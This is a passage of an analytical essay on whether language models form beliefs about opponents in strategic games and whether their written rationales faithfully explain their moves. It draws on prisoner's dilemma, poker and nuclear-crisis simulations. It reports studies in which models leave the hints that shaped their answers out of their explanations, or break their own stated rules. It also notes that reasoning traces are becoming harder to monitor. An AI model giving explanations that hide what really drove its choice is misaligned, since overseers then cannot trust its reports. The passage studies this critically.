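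Some of the mistakes were also reasonable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, Tit for Tat looks exactly like a program that always defects. But Tit for Tat defects only after the model does, so the model helped create the evidence that misled it. This is a small example of Jervis's spiral. The model could have tested its belief by cooperating for a round and seeing whether the opponent then did the same. Its average confidence in the right answer fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten.

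Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for words that the activations favoured, whether or not the model wrote them. Words such as "punish" and "retaliate" came up in about 70% of trace segments against Tit for Tat and Grim, and in under 60% against the two programs that never vary. A model that tracked only the frequency of moves would have little need for such words. However, they are common in writing about this game, and they came up most often against the random program, even though it doesn't punish.

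### Why the link looks weak in one study and strong in the other

The two studies reach different conclusions about how far belief guides action, probably because Sobotka and colleagues told their models to reply with a single letter, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues let theirs reason in writing first. Before it had reasoned, the latter model behaved much like those in the first study. It identified the program that always defects 91% of the time, yet gave defecting, the obvious reply, a probability of only 34%. By the end of its reasoning, that probability was 94%, although its identification had barely improved. It seems to have had the belief from the start and needed the reasoning to act on it.

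Reasoning pushed this model towards defection against every opponent, though, so part of the increase may be unrelated to belief. Results from other models give some support for a role for belief. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason before answering, they mostly lost their bias towards particular letters, and Claude wrote out its view of the opponent while reasoning.

The studies also used different models, games and ways of measuring belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that has identified its opponent has little left to work out before choosing a reply, whereas games with random payoffs require a new calculation each time. A cleaner test would have one reasoning model play the same set of random games with reasoning switched on and off, and compare its choices with its internal beliefs in each case.

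### What the opponent believes and wants

Together, these results suggest that models form a partial picture of the opponent and use it unreliably, and that the newest models form a fuller picture and use it better. But most of this evidence concerns what the opponent tends to do, and deterrence also depends on what the opponent believes.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested whether a model forms and uses beliefs about its opponent in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were algorithms that kept a running estimate of what the model would do next. This estimate served as the opponent's belief, and the researchers knew it exactly. When they asked GPT-5.4 to infer it from the record of play, the model's answers were less accurate than a constant guess. In a separate set of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the best action 66.7% of the time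 when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the true one.

GPT-5.4 could therefore use a belief about its opponent much better than it could form one. This is nearly the opposite of the result for the open-weight models, which registered a good deal about their opponents but used it poorly. The two results may be compatible, because GPT-5.4 had time to reason and had to estimate something harder than a frequency of moves. Xie and colleagues also had to rely on what GPT-5.4 reported, and its activations may have contained more information. The constant guess was hard to beat because the opponents' estimates were typically only about 11 percentage points away from it, and the 54 decisions came from only six matches.

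The hardest version of the A-or-B game comes closest to testing whether a model can infer what an opponent wants. The opponent's two possible types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play and compare that with the record. In easier versions, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time when the prompt stated how often each type plays A, but less than 65% of the time when those frequencies depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue". When the model had only the payoffs to go on, accuracy fell further or levelled off, and was sometimes close to chance.

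Some of this fall reflects the difficulty of the task. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, one type should play A about 51% of the time and the other 70%. After 12 rounds, even a perfect reasoner would confuse the two in about a quarter of cases, compared with a tenth for the types that play A 28% and 63% of the time. Llama chose a best response in 94% of the games with hidden payoffs, but that means little, because A and B are equally good for the model when its opponent plays the equilibrium in a game like the printed one.

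Jervis's advice matters most when two opponents have made the same moves for different reasons. The closest case in these experiments is Tit for Tat after a run of mutual defection, when its record matches that of a program that always defects. The longer the run lasted, the more often the model mistook it for the other program.

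## What a model's stated reasons can show

Much of the case that models reason strategically rests on what they write about their own choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros make the boldest claim for this writing in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They argue that thinking and writing are a single activity for a language model, so it reaches its decision by writing the rationale, which they call "the pathway, not the echo". If they are right, a model's written argument for defecting is the process by which it decided to defect.

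A model's stated reasons can affect its move if it writes them first, because it picks each word based on all the text before it, including its own argument. Payne's nuclear tournament gave those reasons more opportunity to affect the move, because the program passed each model's assessment and forecast word for word to the step where it chose. Payne points out that a model couldn't look ahead to a decision it hadn't made yet.

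But a model can state a reason before its choice without the reason causing that choice. The prompt already contains the payoffs and the opponent's record. If these make defection very likely, the model may write an argument for defection because defection is already the likely choice.

The argument depends on the models writing their private rationales before choosing an action, but they may not have done so. Payne's outline of the final step lists the choice first and the rationale last, within one answer. If the models followed that order, they wrote the rationales after choosing.

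### Do the reasons track the choices?

Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two language models classify a tenth of the rationales from their prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and found that players cooperated less when they discussed the opponent's likely strategy. In matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini models cooperated 83% of the time when they discussed it and 94% when they didn't. The rates for OpenAI's models were 86% and 100%. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model that only made up excuses afterwards wouldn't change its style so predictably.

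A simpler explanation is that many of the rationales without an opponent in them come from the first round, when there is no record to discuss and cooperating is the standard advice. In that case their share should roughly follow the share of first moves, which depends only on how long matches last. It does:

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected share of first moves | Gemini rationales that don't discuss the opponent's strategy | OpenAI rationales that don't |
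|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| 25% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 91% (10 of 11) |

When Gemini doesn't mention its opponent in the shortest matches, Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign of strategic thinking, since an opponent matters less when the game is nearly over. But in most of those cases the opponent hadn't moved yet, so there were no moves to discuss.

They also found that after a betrayal, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when the rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to explain retaliation without mentioning the player who provoked it, even in an excuse written afterwards.

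The study's most persuasive example is a mistake Gemini 2.5 Flash made in the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. One of its rationales began by putting the expected length of the match at four rounds. The correct figure is 1/0.75, or about 1.3 (four would be right for a 25% chance). Gemini then argued that a friendly opening would benefit it over the coming rounds, and cooperated. Of 146 sampled rationales from that tournament that mentioned the time horizon, this was the only one that ended in cooperation.

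The rare move followed an error that would have justified it, as one would expect if the argument drove the choice. But this is only one case, and Gemini may have already been leaning towards cooperating and overestimated the match length to justify it. A good test would be to correct the estimate from four to 1.3 and let the model continue from there, but Payne and Alloui-Cros don't report trying this.

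In an appendix to the nuclear study, Payne lists evidence for and against a connection between the models' stated reasons and their play. In favour, he notes that better forecasting went with better results, that the models' signals and actions followed patterns, and that Claude's stated limit matched its behaviour. The forecasting point rests on only three models, whose ranking by accuracy matched their ranking by wins. That would happen by chance one time in six. The patterns in the signals show that play wasn't random, but not that it was connected to the stated reasons.

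Claude wrote in one game that threatening the enemy's cities showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons", and in 14 games it never chose all-out nuclear war. Someone who read that sentence could have predicted that Claude would keep to the same limit in its other games. But that prediction was easy to get right, because only one player in the whole tournament deliberately chose all-out war.

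Payne cites GPT-5.2's open-ended games as evidence against a connection between the model's stated reasons and its actions, because it described its worsening position accurately but stayed restrained. He thinks its words and actions matched under deadlines. As an example, he says that it reasoned about "certain strategic defeat" and then escalated to strategic nuclear war. But GPT-5.2 wrote those words in the mineral race, where it ordered a limited strike.

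### Answers shaped by the questions

Payne also counts how often the models used ideas from strategic theory. By his count, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none. He compares Gemini's remarks to Schelling's writing on why it can be useful to seem irrational.

In one of these remarks, Gemini wrote that it used its "intuitive with bravado" style and its unpredictability deliberately, as tools, and that it could separate its public ideological fervour from its private, pragmatic calculations. Nearly all of this restates, in the first person, the briefing on Premier Beta, the character it was playing. The briefing lists his decision style as "Intuitive with bravado" and describes him as unpredictable, ideologically fervent, pragmatic and "ultimately calculating".

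Payne offers another remark as an example of Gemini's thinking, but its footnote attributes it to a game that Claude played against itself. The speaker expects its "unpredictable reputation" to keep the other side guessing. The remark comes from turn 1, when each side's only reputation was the one in the briefing, which also says that the premier keeps his adversaries guessing. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the briefing called Beta's leader unpredictable, but he doesn't allow for this in his count.

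A count like this therefore partly measures the prompt. It also measures differences between the models, since GPT-5.2 played Beta too and hardly ever followed the cue. Counting each role separately would help distinguish the two effects, because the briefing describes President Alpha as cautious and deliberative, so a model playing him should have no such lines to repeat.

At least one example passes this check. In a game against itself, Gemini had escalated by accident as Alpha. It wrote that Beta probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this "madman" impression to secure its gains. The term comes from the literature, but the briefing didn't supply the inference. Gemini started from an event in the game that only Alpha could identify as an accident and worked out the false conclusion Beta would draw.

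Other prompts had similar effects. Payne found arguments about a closing window of opportunity in every game about rising and declining powers, and counts this as strong support for a theory about such powers. In one of those games, Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states" that the opportunity may not come again.

Payne also made each model compare its planned action with its forecast of the opponent's. If it planned to act at or above the forecast level, it had to explain why it accepted the risk. Claude wrote that it was "willing to accept the high risk of escalation". Payne contrasts this with GPT-5.2's caution and takes the difference as a sign that the two models had different goals. That may be so, but Claude was following an instruction to write a sentence of this kind.

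The same requirement probably explains a passage that Payne presents as Claude acknowledging its deception. Claude wrote that it was "escalating significantly above my predicted opponent action". It was comparing its action with its forecast of the opponent's, as instructed, and did not mention the public signal it was supposedly betraying.

### A "strictly limited" nuclear war

In the regime survival game, GPT-5.2 described a set of nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the turn ended in all-out nuclear war. This looks like the tournament's widest gap between a model's words and its actions.

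GPT-5.2's signal, explanation and choice all agreed. It publicly signalled and then chose the option at 725, which the ladder describes as multiple tactical strikes with a threat of strategic ones. The war resulted from the simulation's accident rule, which raised that choice by three rungs, the most the rule allowed.

A reader could easily miss this. Payne explains the accident in the main text and several footnotes, but other footnotes record that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, and one adds that it did so while calling its action limited. A reader relying on those other footnotes would count the model's rationale as unfaithful, although it is one of the most accurate explanations in the study.

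Payne explains GPT-5.2's strike by saying that it had built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. But the reasons he quotes from that turn are about the deadline, the lost territory and the nuclear move that GPT-5.2 expected from Gemini. They don't mention a reputation. If rationales show how a model decides, these count against Payne's explanation that the surprise was planned.

### Reasons that don't lead to the decision

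A poker experiment shows how large such measurement errors can be. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the decisions models stated with the moves they then made in Texas Hold'em. At first, a program guessed the stated decision from phrases in the model's reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself 26% of the time. But models mention several moves while reasoning, and the program often picked the wrong one. When Haiku had to put its decision on a labelled line, the contradiction rate fell to 0.7%.

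Haiku therefore did what it said it would do, but its decisions followed less reliably from its reasoning. Wang had it write down its chance of winning the hand, the chance needed to make a call worthwhile, a rule for choosing, and its decision. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the required chance at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning was more than five percentage points above the required chance. It called instead, citing its hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

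Haiku broke its own rule like this in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and in all but one of those 218 it chose the more cautious move. If it had been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions. In a second run, telling it to apply the rule mechanically halved the error rate. DeepSeek's reasoning model made this mistake much less often.

Calling may even have been good poker, since the rule is crude. But a leaning towards caution decided the matter, not the rule, and that leaning appears in the text only as a vague phrase after a precise calculation. In its open-ended games, GPT-5.2 similarly gave an accurate account of a losing position, then stated a wish to keep nuclear risks contained. When a model gives advice, a vague phrase after the analysis may deserve more attention than the analysis itself.

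### Influences that go unmentioned

Haiku's explanation included the reason for its choice, but most research on faithfulness concerns explanations that leave out what influenced the choice. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

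In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, adding hints to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning trace about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the trace with the answer that follows it in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. The answers therefore omitted the hint in about two thirds of cases, and the traces in about 12%. The hints and models differ from Anthropic's, so the results don't measure progress since 2025, but they suggest that a trace is much better evidence than a rationale, which is the kind of text Payne quotes.

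In a crisis simulation, the order of the options or the language of the prompt could influence a model's choice without appearing in its stated reasons. Touchent's results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched more readily when it reasoned in English, but a model's stated reasons are unlikely to include the language it reasoned in.

A reasoning trace is most trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached its answer without writing out the steps. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests this by giving eleven models coded hints, which they can use only after solving a multiplication or a logic puzzle. A model that can't solve it without writing has to show the working in its trace. The models also tended to write out their working when they didn't need to.

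The same distinction applies to strategic writing. Finding the point at which a threat deters, given unfamiliar payoffs, takes several steps, and a trace that shows those steps correctly is good evidence that the model carried them out. A model can call a situation a security dilemma without taking any such steps. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so fewer problems now require a model to write out its steps.

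Readers have little published evidence for judging how far to trust a particular model's stated reasons. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report results in its safety framework reports.

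### People misreport their reasons too

Payne points out that nobody can directly observe how reasons lead to choices in people either, and psychologists have long known that people's accounts of their reasons can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

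Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by drawing on common ideas about why someone would make it. Language models have learned a great many such ideas. A model that picks the first option on a list and then cites payoffs as its reason is acting much like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

This experiment doesn't show that the shoppers couldn't judge stockings. Similarly, an unfaithful rationale removes one piece of evidence that a model understands strategy, but it doesn't show that the model lacks that understanding.

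The comparison with the shoppers is imperfect because they explained themselves after choosing, so their explanations couldn't have affected the choice. A model often writes its reasoning first, which can help it choose. *Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight frontier models on games they had to learn by playing. They solved 11 to 65% of levels, depending on the model, when their earlier reasoning was left in the conversation, and 13 to 31% when only the record of moves and results was left. The written reasoning evidently helped most of them, but it could help without being an accurate account of how they decided.

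People also have to answer for the reasons they give, as when a minister who argues in cabinet for a blockade faces colleagues who remember the argument. A model may give a different reason each time it runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models' explanations reflect real introspection. It also cautions against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness, because the same prompt can produce different answers with different explanations.

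In another respect, models are easier to study than people. An experimenter can return a model to the moment before a decision, change one sentence and run it again, which historians can't do with a president.

### What rationales are good for

A rationale can help predict what a model will do next, even if it is a poor record of how the model decided. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanation of an earlier choice. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. More reasoning by the model brought little further improvement.

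Two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong even then. Still, this kind of test would be useful for the nuclear games. Someone could read a model's rationales from one scenario, predict its moves in another, and check whether those predictions were more accurate than those of a person who had seen only the moves from the first. This would be a fairer test of the rationales than counting their references to Schelling.

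Rationales also expose errors. Readers can see Gemini's four-round match only because Gemini wrote the number down. In Wang's experiment, 38% of Haiku's explicable mistakes came from a badly wrong estimate of its chance of winning, which anyone could check. A staff officer can also check a model's claims about troop numbers or treaty terms, whether or not its recommendation depended on them.

The best test of a stated reason is to change the facts it refers to. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a general version, in which a tester alters the factor that a model called decisive in the prompt and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. This test would suit Claude's opening in the first-strike game, where it gave doubtful intelligence as its reason for not launching. If that was the real reason, Claude should be more willing to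 launch when the briefing reports excellent intelligence. If it still declines and gives a different reason, the decision probably came from a general reluctance to strike first.

An experimenter can also edit the reasons themselves, but needs a control, because even irrelevant text can change how a model ranks moves. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had one model rank the legal moves in 50 chess endgames. Given only the board, the model put the correct move among its top three 42% of the time. When Parfenova added a short explanation taken from a different puzzle, this fell to 26%.

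Editing a model's stated reasons shows that it acts on them only if its move changes in the direction the new reason supports and an irrelevant passage of similar length doesn't have the same effect. For example, if an experimenter replaced "they are bluffing" with "they will retaliate" in a nuclear game, a model that acts on its reasons should become more careful. A passage about fishing quotas should make no difference.

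### Borrowed authority

Strategic vocabulary makes advice sound expert, but it may not make it better. Parfenova also checked whether explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, used the standard ideas for each type of endgame. Parfenova then removed the moves from the explanations and had the same model work out, from the board and the remaining text, which move each one defended. In rook endings, it succeeded 52% of the time when the explanation used the standard ideas and 40% when it didn't. (Two other models given the same task recovered at most 10% of the moves overall.) But the move was correct only 9% of the time when the explanation used those ideas, compared with 14% when it didn't. Explanations that used the standard ideas pointed more clearly to the chosen move, at least for the model that wrote them, but the moves were no better.

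Readers may not notice the difference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible, and cites a review of about 60 studies in which people tended to accept AI advice without checking it properly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, warns that military users may trust automated advice too much or dismiss it too soon. It also notes that there has been little research on how these users behave.

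A model's stated reasons are most dangerous when the person asking has already made up their mind. A commander who wants to move missiles forward can ask a model for an assessment and receive a page on credibility and resolve. The decision then reaches the next level of command looking like the result of analysis, although the wording of the question may have shaped the page more than the crisis did. One might call this decision laundering. It can happen without anyone intending it, even when the model's advice is right.

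A simple precaution is to ask the model for a second memo recommending the opposite. If its case for pulling the missiles back is just as good, the first memo was no reason for the commander to move them forward.
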